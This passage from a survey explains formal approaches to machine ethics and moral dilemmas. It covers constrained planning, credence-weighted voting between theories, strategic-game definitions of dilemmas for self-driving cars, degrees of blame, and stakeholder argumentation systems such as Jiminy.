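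Average run times across the seven configurations, two of which had a budget, ranged from 43.6 to 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. But the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner examined at least 243 of them in each configuration with a reported count. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Planning within a moral constraint

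Ethically compliant planning keeps a single reward for the task but considers only policies that satisfy a moral principle. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) defines such a system by a decision-making model, an ethical context that supplies the morally relevant information, and a moral principle that classifies every policy as moral or immoral. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) offers versions for divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics, and demonstrates the approach in driving simulations and a user study with planning and robotics experts.

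The advantage of the separation is that no amount of task reward can offset a violation. If a delivery van endangers a pedestrian, arriving early cannot make up for it. But the principle may rule out every policy. Suppose Hal's principle requires him not to steal and to have at least an even chance of surviving. Waiting gives him only a 0.16 chance, and the other two policies involve theft, so no policy qualifies.

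Kolker and colleagues' planner would instead return the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. The designer can still tell from a score above 0 that the agent faced a dilemma. Their planner can also be left with no policy to return if every policy that reaches the goal exceeds the budget. Kolker and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that at least one policy reaches the goal within the budget.

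### Voting between theories

A designer who is unsure which theory is right may still think one more likely than another. The designer can express this with credences but not with a ranking. Each theory's credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences of all the theories add up to 1. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) use credences to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring.

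The obvious method is to add up the theories' scores for each action, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman's double trolley problem shows the difficulty with this. In this version, a trolley is heading for ten people. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop it, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad.

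| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

With equal credences, switching has the best total. But if we multiply every deontological score by 100, doing nothing has the best total, even though the theory's ranking of the options hasn't changed. Utilitarian and deontological scores have no common unit, so the designer has no basis for choosing one scale over another.

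Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale of its scores. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to use for or against actions over time, and the method weights those votes by the theory's credence. A separate learning process chooses each theory's votes, trying to get the best results for that theory.

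This encourages tactical voting. In a single trolley problem, each theory spends its whole budget on the action it ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many lives are at stake. In the double problem, the agent pushes or does nothing and practically never switches, even though switching is the natural compromise. Facing two trolley problems in a row helps somewhat, because a theory can then benefit from saving votes for a decision that may matter more.

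Variance voting prevents these tactics by calculating the votes directly from the scores. For each theory, it subtracts the average score from each action's score, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary), and multiplies by the credence in that theory. With equal credences, switching in the table gets 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27. Multiplying one theory's scores by 100 no longer changes the result.

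The full method averages the variance over all the situations the agent encounters, so a theory has more influence in situations where its scores differ more than usual. In Ecoffet and Lehman's simulations, the agent switched more readily as the number of people on the main track grew.

Variance voting has a different weakness, which follows from Arrow's theorem. An option that isn't the best under any theory can still change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action to the ordinary trolley problem, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. Neither theory ranks it first, but it widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and ten looks small. If we standardise the scores within this one situation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch the trolley rises from just over 50% to about 77%. Doomsday is easy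 to exclude here, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to exclude such options in more complex cases.

Voting also differs from Kolker and colleagues' method in Hal's case. If Hal can only take the insulin or wait, standardising gives each theory a vote of 1 for its preferred action and −1 for the other. Equal credences then produce a tie, and Hal follows any theory whose credence exceeds one half. Under Kolker and colleagues' method, Hal waits if the theories are ranked equally.

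## What changes when several agents face a dilemma together?

The model of Hal's decision treats everything that happens to Carla as chance. But Carla could make choices too, and what one agent can bring about depends on what the others do. The choice between Alice's death and Bob's in the first section came from *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, by Pavel Naumov and Rui-Jie Yew. The paper defines dilemmas for single agents and for coalitions, which are groups of agents that choose their actions jointly.

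### The game and the dilemma formula

In Naumov and Yew's game, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and the combination determines which states can come next. Several states may be possible, which allows for chance, or none, in which case the game ends. Each action also has a cost for each agent, and in every state each agent must have at least one action with zero cost to itself.

The formula [C: X] means that coalition C faces a dilemma between the statements in the set X. It is true in a state if two conditions hold:

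- Each joint action open to C guarantees that some particular statement in X will be true, whatever the agents outside C do.
- No smaller set of these statements has that property.

Under the first condition, an action that leaves the victim to chance removes the dilemma between Alice's death and Bob's, because it guarantees neither death in particular. The second condition excludes irrelevant outcomes. Without it, anyone choosing between Alice's death and Bob's would also face a dilemma among Alice's death, Bob's death and rain on Tuesday.

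### Two cars on a four-lane road

Naumov and Yew's main example has four pedestrians stranded on a busy four-lane highway. Two self-driving cars, a and b, are heading for them and cannot stop in time. Each car can pull left, go straight or pull right, but pulling right takes car a into bus c and car b into bus d. The table shows who dies, where a and b stand for the passengers in each car, and c and d for some of the passengers in each bus.

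| | b pulls left | b goes straight | b pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a pulls left** | pedestrians | a and b | b and d |
| **a goes straight** | a and b | pedestrians | b and d |
| **a pulls right** | a and c | a and c | a, b, c and d |

If car a pulls right, a and c die whatever car b does. If it pulls left or goes straight, the result depends on car b, and car a can be sure only that one of three things will happen. On its own, car a therefore faces a dilemma between "a and c die" and "the pedestrians die, or a and b die, or b and d die". By the same reasoning, car b's dilemma is between "b and d die" and "the pedestrians die, or a and b die, or a and c die".

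If the cars decide together, they can choose any cell in the table. Their joint dilemma is between four statements: the pedestrians die, a and b die, a and c die, or b and d die. The cell in which both cars pull right is not listed separately because it already makes three of these statements true. Cooperating makes the choice more definite and more uncomfortable, because together the cars can guarantee that the pedestrians die, which neither could do alone.

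### Limits on sacrifice

The full formula is [C: X]ₛ, where s sets the largest sacrifice that each agent will accept. We ignore any combination of actions in which some agent exceeds its limit.

In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, suggested that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The company later retracted this, saying that German law did not permit choosing one person over another. Naumov and Yew model the original policy by defining an action's cost as the number of occupants it is guaranteed to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum, and setting the limit on cost at zero.

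If car a follows this policy, it cannot pull right, because that would certainly kill its passengers. It may still pull left, because whether that kills them depends on car b. Car a then no longer faces a dilemma. Whatever it does, the pedestrians die, or a and b die, or b and d die.

Car b's dilemma also changes, even though its own options and limits stay the same. A crash between car a and bus c is no longer possible, so car b now chooses between "b and d die" and "the pedestrians die, or a and b die". Its software would need information about car a's policy to use this fact.

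Suppose both cars follow the policy and decide together. Pulling left and going straight are both within the limit, because neither is guaranteed to kill a car's own passengers. But if one car pulls left and the other goes straight, they collide head-on. The cars can therefore choose a joint plan that is certain to kill all their passengers, even though each follows a policy against sacrificing its own. Applying the limit to joint decisions would rule out this plan and leave only plans that kill the pedestrians. Naumov and Yew think von Hugo meant the policy to apply to individual cars, because a fleet with a joint limit might sacrifice a passenger in one car to save two in another.

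Costs can also represent other rules, such as a German rule for autonomous vehicles that prefers damage to property over a human death. If four actions are guaranteed to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and a limit of zero allows only the two that kill 5. An absolute prohibition becomes an infinite cost. But because at least one action must always have a cost of zero, the model cannot represent a strict dilemma as a believer in absolute prohibitions understands it, in which every available action is forbidden.

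### Why blame is not enough

A dilemma could be defined as a situation in which the agent will be to blame for something whatever it does. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives a standard formal account of blame. A coalition is blameable for a statement if the statement is true and the coalition had a strategy that would have prevented it. This definition comes from the principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In the paper's example, a man's four-year-old relative found his gun and accidentally shot and killed a younger child. Nothing the man did made the death certain, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

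Naumov and Yew prove that no formula about blame can express their notion of a dilemma. Their proof uses the two games with Alice and Bob, where action L kills Alice, R kills Bob, and N is the extra action in the second game. If Alice dies, the agent is blameable for her death in both games, because R would have saved her. The agent is not blameable for "Alice or Bob dies" in either game, because it could not have prevented that.

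The proof extends this to every statement built from blame and ordinary logical connectives. It works because N gives the agent no new power to prevent anything. N can lead to either death, so it rules out a statement only if the statement is false in both outcomes, and then L rules it out too. The games are therefore identical in terms of blame, but the agent faces a dilemma only in the game without N.

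An agent can also avoid a dilemma because of ignorance. If it cannot tell whether L kills Alice and R kills Bob or the other way round, it cannot knowingly choose the victim, so Naumov and Yew say that it faces no dilemma. Ignorance had the opposite effect in the quasi-dilemmas of Kasenberg and colleagues, where an agent that overlooked a harmless option seemed to face a dilemma when it did not.

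The definition accounts for ignorance by requiring each guarantee to hold in every state that the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one. A coalition can distinguish two states if any of its members can. An agent that does not know which action kills whom can therefore face a dilemma jointly with a partner that does know. This holds even if the two have exchanged no messages, which seems wrong for software agents.

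### Four axioms and a completeness theorem

The axioms use a weaker notion that drops the second condition. A coalition faces a weak dilemma between the statements in X if each of its joint actions guarantees one of them, whether or not a smaller set would do. The four axioms are:

- **Combination:** if each joint action of C guarantees a statement in X and also one in Y, then it guarantees a combination of the two. If C's choice settles who dies and also whether the firm gets paid, it settles a pair such as "Alice dies and the firm gets paid".
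- **Monotonicity:** if C faces a dilemma between the statements in X, any larger coalition faces at least a weak dilemma between them, and so does C itself if the limits on sacrifice become tighter.
- **Minimality:** if C faces a dilemma between the statements in X, it does not face one between only some of them.
- **No alternatives:** if X contains a single statement, that statement will be true whatever C does, so it makes no difference which coalition we ask about.

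Combination and monotonicity yield only weak dilemmas because some statements may become unnecessary. For example, tightening car a's limit to zero made one of its two statements unnecessary.

Naumov and Yew prove that these axioms, together with ordinary propositional logic and three rules of inference, are sound and strongly complete. Soundness means that, in every game, whatever we derive from true premises is true. Strong completeness means that if a conclusion is true wherever a set of premises is true, we can derive it from them, even if the set is infinite. We can therefore derive every general law about [C: X]ₛ in this system. However, the theorem would hold even if the definition of [C: X]ₛ were a poor account of dilemmas.

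### Does the definition pick out dilemmas?

Someone who must choose between tea and coffee satisfies both conditions. Choosing tea guarantees "you drink tea", choosing coffee guarantees "you drink coffee", and neither statement is enough by itself. The definition doesn't require the statements to be bad, so it describes forced choices, of which moral dilemmas are one kind.

The obvious fix is to require that every statement in X describe a violation of some moral requirement. This excludes the drinks example and keeps the road example. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) instead defines a moral conflict in terms of the agent's values, what its actions do, and the state it starts from. It also distinguishes between conflicts that arise from every starting state and conflicts that arise whatever the actions do. A soldier ordered both to fight and not to fight faces the second kind, whereas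 the robot at the bridge faces a conflict only because of its circumstances. But the paper calls any conflict between an agent's values "moral", so someone firmly committed to both drinks might still face a moral conflict under its definition.

The definition also excludes some cases that look like dilemmas, because a guarantee allows no exceptions. Hal had a 0.16 chance of surviving if he waited both hours. Waiting does not guarantee his death, so under this definition he does not face a dilemma between stealing and dying. Describing the choice as one between stealing and going without insulin restores the dilemma, but then the result depends on how we word the statements.

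Chance causes a further problem, because an agent that can toss a coin and act on the result has something like action N, and so has no dilemma between Alice and Bob. The robot in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, which picks between its duties at random, would escape its dilemma in the same way. This result may suit a philosopher who thinks the wrong lies in selecting the victim, but it is less useful to a designer, who still has to decide whether the robot should toss the coin.

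Even when the definition gives the right verdict, it does not recommend an action. The limits on sacrifice rule out some actions but do not rank the rest. Car a needs a ranking of the outcomes and a way to compare "a and c die" with a statement whose meaning for the people involved depends on car b. A coalition needs a ranking that its members accept, which is harder to find if their ethics differ.

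### Choosing without knowing what the others will do

Grandi, Lorini and Parker's *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* assumes that all the agents share one list of values in order of priority. It ranks outcomes lexicographically, so the outcome that satisfies more top-priority values is better, and lower levels only break ties. It writes the values in linear temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually", so a value can concern either how things end or what agents do along the way.

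Their example is a childcare robot, Rob, that shares toys between Adam and Beth. The values, in order of importance, are that each child ends up with at least one toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children end up with equal numbers. If Rob has two toys and a central planner controls everyone, the solution is one toy each. With only one toy, no plan satisfies all the values, and the best Rob can do is give it to one of the children. The method does not determine which child, for the same reason that ranking Sophie's duties did not help her. If equality came first, Rob would keep the toy.

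Without a central planner, Rob does not know what the children will do. An optimistic agent judges each plan by its best possible outcome, and a pessimistic agent by its worst. Pessimism does not help Rob choose, because Adam could block Rob's every move while Beth breaks as many values as possible, so all his plans have equally bad worst cases. Optimism at least lets him rule out taking toys from the children, since that breaks a value even in the best case.

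Optimism fails in another of Grandi and colleagues' examples, in which somebody has to empty a bin. Each agent's best case is an empty bin whether it does the job or leaves it to someone else, so an optimistic agent has no reason to do it. If all the agents leave the job to others, the bin stays full.

The two approaches can also give opposite answers. Suppose the cars on the highway put the pedestrians' lives first, then those of the bus passengers, then those of the people in the cars. If car a pulls left or goes straight, the best case is a head-on collision, which spares the pedestrians and both buses. If it pulls right, even the best case includes deaths on bus c, so an optimist does not pull right. A pessimist does, because only pulling right guarantees that the pedestrians survive.

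Neither approach determines whether car a should pull left or go straight, since the same outcomes are possible either way. Two plans lead to the head-on collision, which is the best joint outcome under this ranking. Car a can pull left while b goes straight, or the reverse. If each car follows its part of a different plan, the pedestrians die. The cars therefore need to agree on a plan as well as share a ranking.

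Grandi and colleagues add two kinds of blame that an agent can anticipate. An agent is actively blameworthy if its plan guarantees a violation that was avoidable. It is passively blameworthy if the violation occurs given what the others do, and a different plan of its own would have prevented it. An agent that leaves the bin risks passive blame, so one that wants to avoid blame empties it. Taking a toy makes Rob both actively and passively blameworthy, and he avoids both kinds of blame by leaving the children's toys alone.

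On the highway, however, every option carries some blame:

| Car a's action | Active blame for the deaths of | Possible passive blame for the deaths of |
|---|---|---|
| Pull left or go straight | nobody | pedestrians, a, b |
| Pull right | a, c | a, c |

A car designed to avoid only active blame pulls left or goes straight, while one designed to avoid any blame for what happens to the pedestrians pulls right. Grandi and colleagues do not propose a rule for comparing plans by blame, and they assume that agents know the state of the world and that the effects of actions are certain. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) allows uncertainty about the starting state and uses anticipated responsibility to select plans. But it leaves to future work the comparison of plans by responsibility for several outcomes, which is needed to handle a dilemma.

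### When nobody is to blame, or everybody is

Passive blame holds the other agents' actions fixed. Naumov and Tao's definition is more demanding, because the agent must have had a strategy that worked whatever the others did. If the cars collide head-on, each could have avoided the collision given what the other did, so both are passively blameworthy. But neither car had an action that was certain to prevent "a and b die". Even pulling right could fail, because if both cars pull right, everyone in both cars dies. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the pair is therefore to blame, but neither car is individually.

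*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls this a responsibility gap and mentions blaming the group as one remedy. If the pedestrians die, the opposite problem arises. Either car could have guaranteed their survival by pulling right, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other.

Taking turns can make it possible to hold an agent responsible. If car b moved second and could see what car a had done, it could always avoid a head-on collision, so it would be to blame if one happened. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a case where taking turns is not always enough, in which three factories' pollution may kill fish. Deciding simultaneously is probably the worst arrangement for holding individual factories responsible, but even if they decide in order, some sequences of decisions leave nobody responsible.

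In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study shared blame among agents that act in turn and see all earlier moves. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. They prove that two agents can rule out shared responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, able to secure any outcome from the start. With more agents, the only way to do so is an elected dictatorship, in which every sequence of moves reaches a point where one agent can decide the outcome alone.

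*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows, in a matching result, that a mechanism avoids gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. A designer who wants some individual agent to be answerable for each outcome therefore has to let one agent make the final decision. In a majority vote by secret ballot, no single voter could have guaranteed a different result, so the vote avoids shared responsibility without a dictator but leaves a gap.

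### Degrees of blame

If every option carries some blame, it would help to know how much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action an agent took with each alternative. For a bad outcome, the blameworthiness of action A relative to alternative B is

δ × (N − k) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome was under A than under the alternative B, or 0 if it was no more likely. k is the extra cost of B to the agent, or 0 if B was no more costly. N is larger than any action's cost, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

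In one case, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. An agent that does nothing is not to blame for the five deaths. Ignoring costs, its blame for the sixth is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The cost term is for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made Tom's death certain, so δ = 1. If we set the cost of Bob's life at 100, his blame is about 0.01 when N is 101, but 0.9 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

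Which cost to count is also debatable. Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, imagine a man on his way to buy a wheelchair for his ill child for 1,000 yuan. He passes an injured girl whose treatment would cost him the same amount. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure counts only the extra cost of helping her, which is zero, so it does not reduce his blame for passing by. Cao and Naumov instead count the full 1,000 yuan, which seems fairer to him. They concede that the extra cost is the better measure when a firm skimps on safety to save a small sum.

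Degrees of blame can separate options that the earlier criteria could not. Suppose car a assigns probability 0.6 to car b pulling left, 0.3 to it going straight and 0.1 to it pulling right. Ignoring costs, car a's blame for the pedestrians' deaths is 0.6 if it pulls left and 0.3 if it goes straight. Its blame for its own passengers' deaths is 0 if it pulls left and 0.3 if it goes straight. Going straight therefore carries less blame for the pedestrians' deaths, while pulling left carries less for the passengers'. Since each degree concerns a single outcome, the car still needs a ranking to choose between the two actions.

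An agent can have a high degree of blame without having chosen wrongly. In the ordinary trolley problem, someone who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy, in this sense, for the one death.

The measure can also assign almost no blame to each member of a group. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, fish stocks collapse if more than a couple of fishermen fail to limit their catch, and none of them limits it. Suppose there are ten fishermen, the stocks can survive two who overfish, and each fisherman thinks that every other has only a 10% chance of limiting his catch. One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly two of the other nine overfish. The probability of this is about three in a million, so his degree of blame is also about three in a million. The group has a degree of blame close to 1 when treated as a single agent, because together the fishermen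 could easily have saved the fish.

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) therefore start with the group's blame and divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a standard tool from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blame when members join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. Friedenberg and Halpern show that only this division satisfies a number of desirable properties. If the ten fishermen are alike, each gets a tenth of the blame.

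Blame need not be divided equally. Cao and Naumov describe three people who walk past an injured child. Either of the first two could have saved her, but the third arrives too late. Suppose a group's blame is 1 if it could have saved her and 0 if it could not. Whichever of the first two joins the group earlier adds all the blame, so averaged over all orders of joining, each gets one half and the third gets none.

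## How can agents with different ethics reach one decision?

The passers-by who share the blame for the injured child agree that one of them should have saved her, but agents that act for different users may disagree about what counts as a bad outcome or which rule matters most. To deal with such a disagreement, an agent needs a representation of its own ethics and a way to work out what another agent's ethics imply.

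*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) proposes a model that separates a theory of the good from a theory of the right. The theory of the good classifies actions as good or bad. The theory of the right uses those classifications, along with the agent's desires and abilities, to determine which actions are acceptable. For example, a starving orphan who steals an apple does something bad under most theories of the good, but the theft is acceptable under some theories of the right.

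### From beliefs to a preferred action

The agent reaches a decision in four steps:

1. **Awareness.** It observes the situation and updates its beliefs and desires.
2. **Evaluation.** It works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which are possible.
3. **Goodness.** It uses its moral values and rules to decide which actions are moral. The agent stores each value with the actions that support it, so that giving to a poor person supports generosity. A rule attaches a verdict to an action or a value in some situation, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good".
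4. **Rightness.** It tests each action against several ethical principles and uses a ranking of those principles to choose.

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last step with a case that the philosopher Benjamin Constant raised against Kant. A householder is hiding a fugitive. A killer arrives, asks where the fugitive is, and threatens to kill the householder if he doesn't cooperate. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble with the killer. He has three principles. The first approves any possible action that a moral rule or a desire supports, the second rejects any action that a moral rule forbids, and the third is the principle of double effect.

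| Action | Some rule or desire supports it | No rule forbids it | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | pass | fail | pass |
| Lie | pass | fail | fail |
| Refuse to answer | pass | pass | pass |

The householder ranks double effect highest, then the test for forbidden actions, then the test for support. Telling the truth and refusing both satisfy double effect, but only refusing passes the test for forbidden actions, so he refuses. If he looked only at the highest principle that any action satisfies, telling the truth and refusing would tie.

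The ranking does not affect the result in this example, however, because refusing passes every test and so wins under any order of the principles. If the killer would take silence as an answer, the householder could only lie or tell the truth. With the other entries in the table unchanged, telling the truth would pass every test that lying passes and one more, so the householder would betray the fugitive under any order. Many people would find that conclusion unacceptable. It comes from the entries in the table, especially the verdict that telling the truth satisfies double effect.

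### Judging another agent

Cointe and colleagues tested the model with a program about Robin Hood, written in the same rule language as the small program for Hal. The characters can give, steal, tax, court someone or wait. Robin wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and he believes generosity to the poor is moral. Only Paul is poor. Robin ranks six principles, and the highest requires an action that is possible, moral and desired. None of his 11 options satisfies it. Only giving to Paul satisfies the second principle, so he does that. If he swapped the second and third principles, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian would tie for first.

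Robin then learns that Little John has given money to Peter. He can judge this with different amounts of information:

- **None.** Robin uses his own beliefs, rules and principles throughout. Peter is not poor as far as Robin knows, so he judges Little John unethical.
- **Partial.** Robin substitutes some of what he knows about Little John. In the program, he adopts Little John's beliefs that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and now judges him ethical.
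- **Full.** Robin substitutes all of Little John's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, reproduces his whole decision, and compares the result with his own.

Partial information can also mean knowing only the other agent's theory of the good or only its theory of the right. Knowing only the theory of the good is useful for judging people who have special duties. For example, someone who is not a doctor can check a doctor's conduct against a medical code.

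A fully informed judgement shows whether agents follow their own ethics, not whether those ethics are good. If heavy taxes are moral under Prince John's rules, Robin may judge them rightful by Prince John's standards. Cointe and colleagues accept that every judgement is relative to the beliefs, rules and principles used to make it.

These judgements can help an agent decide whom to work with or punish, but they do not produce a joint decision. If Robin and Little John have one purse between them, Robin may understand why Little John wants to give it to Peter but still want to give it to Paul. They disagree about who is poor, so they could settle the dispute by checking. Checking would not help if they agreed on the facts but ranked their principles differently.

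### Jiminy: settling the dispute by argument

Jiminy, which takes its name from the cricket who advises Pinocchio, gives each stakeholder a software representative that supplies norms. A program turns the norms into arguments and computes which of them stand. In the first version, by Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and has to decide whether to call the police. The original case has three stakeholders, but two are enough to show how the method works:

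- **The family:** a child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly, the house should tell parents about bad behaviour, and once the parents know, it should not call the police. These norms serve health, responsibility and autonomy respectively.
- **The law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and the house should tell the police about illegal behaviour. These norms serve health and legality.

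The family's norms yield an argument against calling the police, and the law's norms yield one for calling them. Each attacks the other. The teenager, who also belongs to the family, can add that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal. If nothing attacks this argument, it defeats the law's argument, and the house tells only the parents, without needing a vote or ranking. But in the example, the house has evidence that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument and leaves the two original arguments tied. One preferred extension contains the argument for calling the police, and the other contains the argument against.

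To break the tie, Liao and colleagues compare the values behind the two extensions. They rank legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, being good to consumers, and health. They consider two rules for comparing groups of values. Under the "democratic" rule, a group is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other group, it contains one that ranks at least as high. With a complete ranking, this amounts to comparing the highest value in each group. Legality ranks above responsibility, so the house calls the police. The "elitist" rule amounts to comparing the lowest values. Health is the lowest in both groups, so the tie remains.

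The elitist rule has the strange consequence that each side does better by leaving its concern for a child's health out of its norms. If the law's norms covered only legality, its lowest value would be legality, and the house would call the police. If instead the family left out health, its lowest value would be autonomy, and the house would tell only the parents.

Someone also has to rank the values. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to do this for many systems, and suggest that users could do it themselves where little is at stake. They also note that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

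### Four levels and a smart speaker

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) does not assume a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders, because the stakeholders may never agree on one. In its example, a smart speaker with three stakeholders collects data and picks up signs of a serious danger to society. The law requires the speaker to obey it, and requires anyone doing business legally in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The household wants the speaker to protect its privacy, but also to report grave dangers to the authorities. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects danger. The manufacturer also counts being registered in Norway as doing business legally there.

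Jiminy looks for a recommendation without conflicting obligations at four levels:

1. **Each stakeholder separately.** The law's arguments support complying with the law, the manufacturer's support collecting data, and the household's support protecting privacy, because its argument for privacy defeats its argument for reporting. Every pair of stakeholders is in conflict.
2. **All the arguments together.** Two positions survive. The speaker can collect data and report the danger, or it can protect privacy.
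3. **All the norms together.** An argument can now combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's definition and the law's requirement together yield a new argument for following the GDPR. This makes matters worse, because three positions now survive: comply with the law, follow the GDPR and report; collect data and report; or follow the GDPR and protect privacy.
4. **Rules about who prevails.** Jiminy has its own rules for ranking stakeholders in particular situations. When a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. When there is a danger, the law outranks the household. Only the first position survives, so the speaker complies with the law, follows the GDPR and reports the danger.

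Pooling the norms can also resolve a conflict. In another version, the law has no GDPR requirement but permits firms doing business legally in Norway not to protect privacy. The permission applies only because of the manufacturer's definition, so it has no effect until the third level, where it acts as an exception to the household's privacy norm. The only position left is to comply with the law and report the danger, so Jiminy does not need to rank anyone.

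The law affects the result at the fourth level only indirectly, since the norm requiring the speaker to report comes from the household, not the law. That norm survives because the law's higher rank defeats the household's other norm, about privacy. The defeat depends on the example listing complying with the law and protecting privacy as incompatible, which is odd when the law includes the GDPR. Removing that incompatibility would change the set of attacks, so the list of incompatibilities needs as much scrutiny as the norms.

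Even the fourth level may leave a tie. Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy could then let the agent choose freely among its actions, or pass on the obligations from as many of the surviving positions as possible without including a conflict, depending on the agent and the situation. Stakeholders cannot gain priority merely by describing the situation in their own favour. For example, if a rule gives the law priority in emergencies, but another stakeholder has an undefeated argument that there is no emergency, the law does not get priority.

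### What a Jiminy agreement is worth

A minority can do well under Jiminy because the program does not count supporters. One unanswered argument, such as the teenager's, can defeat an argument that everyone else supports. But a stakeholder that loses at the fourth level may lose only because of its rank. People with no representative among the stakeholders, such as the smart home's neighbours, have no influence.

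The program also computes the "agreement" itself. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that a device often has to decide in real time, so stakeholders cannot simply send it their views, and a symbolic model has to represent them. Stakeholders never see the result beforehand or consent to it, but they can get an explanation. The household can learn that its privacy argument failed because the law takes priority when there is a danger, and can then dispute that rule. This is an advantage, but an argument that survives every recorded attack may still be a bad one if the recorded norms are flawed or an attack is missing.

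Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain in an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor* why designers don't resolve these conflicts once, before selling the speaker, even though they have to identify the sensitive situations in advance. A device's stakeholders change over its lifetime, and keeping their norms separate makes it possible to add or remove a stakeholder and to see who supported which decision. The researchers also say that it is still difficult to evaluate the shortcomings of any method for resolving moral conflicts.

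### Voting with learned preferences

Liao and colleagues explicitly reject majority rule as a way to evaluate whether an action is moral. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, take nearly the opposite approach. If we cannot agree on the right ethical principles, a self-driving car could do what people would vote for. There is no time for a vote before a crash, so the system predicts the result:

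1. It collects people's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. It learns a model of each person's preferences. The model describes an outcome by features, such as how many people die and whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and gives each feature a weight. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the outcome with the higher score.
3. It averages the weights to get one summary model.
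4. When the car faces a dilemma, it chooses the option with the highest score in the summary model.

The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors an unavoidable crash and asks which of two outcomes they prefer. About 1.3 million people made about 18 million choices, an average of roughly 14 each.

Voting rules often disagree about who should win, so the designer would normally have to defend the one used in the last step. The main mathematical result, proved by Noothigattu and colleagues, is that a large class of common rules all choose the same option if preferences follow the summary model. Under that model, any ranking that puts the highest-scoring option above another is at least as likely as the same ranking with those two swapped. Every rule in the class selects an option with this advantage, so the rules agree. Like the van's weighted sum, the single score also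 rules out majority cycles.

Averaging the weights is an approximation, so Noothigattu and colleagues also compared the summary model's choices with votes among the individual models. They matched in well over 90% of cases. This is good evidence that averaging predicts the vote, but it does not show whether the car should obey the vote.

Averaging people's weights can make a minority lose every time. Suppose 60 people give the safety of passengers a weight of +1 relative to pedestrians, and 40 people give it −1. The average is +0.2, so if nothing else differs between the options, the car favours passengers in every crash, not in 60% of them. The 40 would prevail if they each gave a weight of −2, because the average would then be −0.2. But the size of a person's weights largely reflects how consistently they answer, so the method may give more influence to people who are sure of themselves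 than to people who see both sides.

The people represented are those who visited the website, and their answers may depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Liao and colleagues point out that pedestrians would prefer a car that hits a wall and kills its one passenger to a car that kills several pedestrians, but they would not want to buy the first car. Polling the same people as pedestrians and then as car buyers could therefore give opposite results.

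### Agents that propose rules to each other

Stakeholders in Jiminy submit their norms and wait for the result. In *Dialogues on moral theories*, by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), agents propose better alternatives to the current moral theory, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. The dialogue begins with an arbitrary theory. In each round, agents propose alternatives and a choice function selects one as the new current theory. The dialogue ends when no agent has anything to propose.

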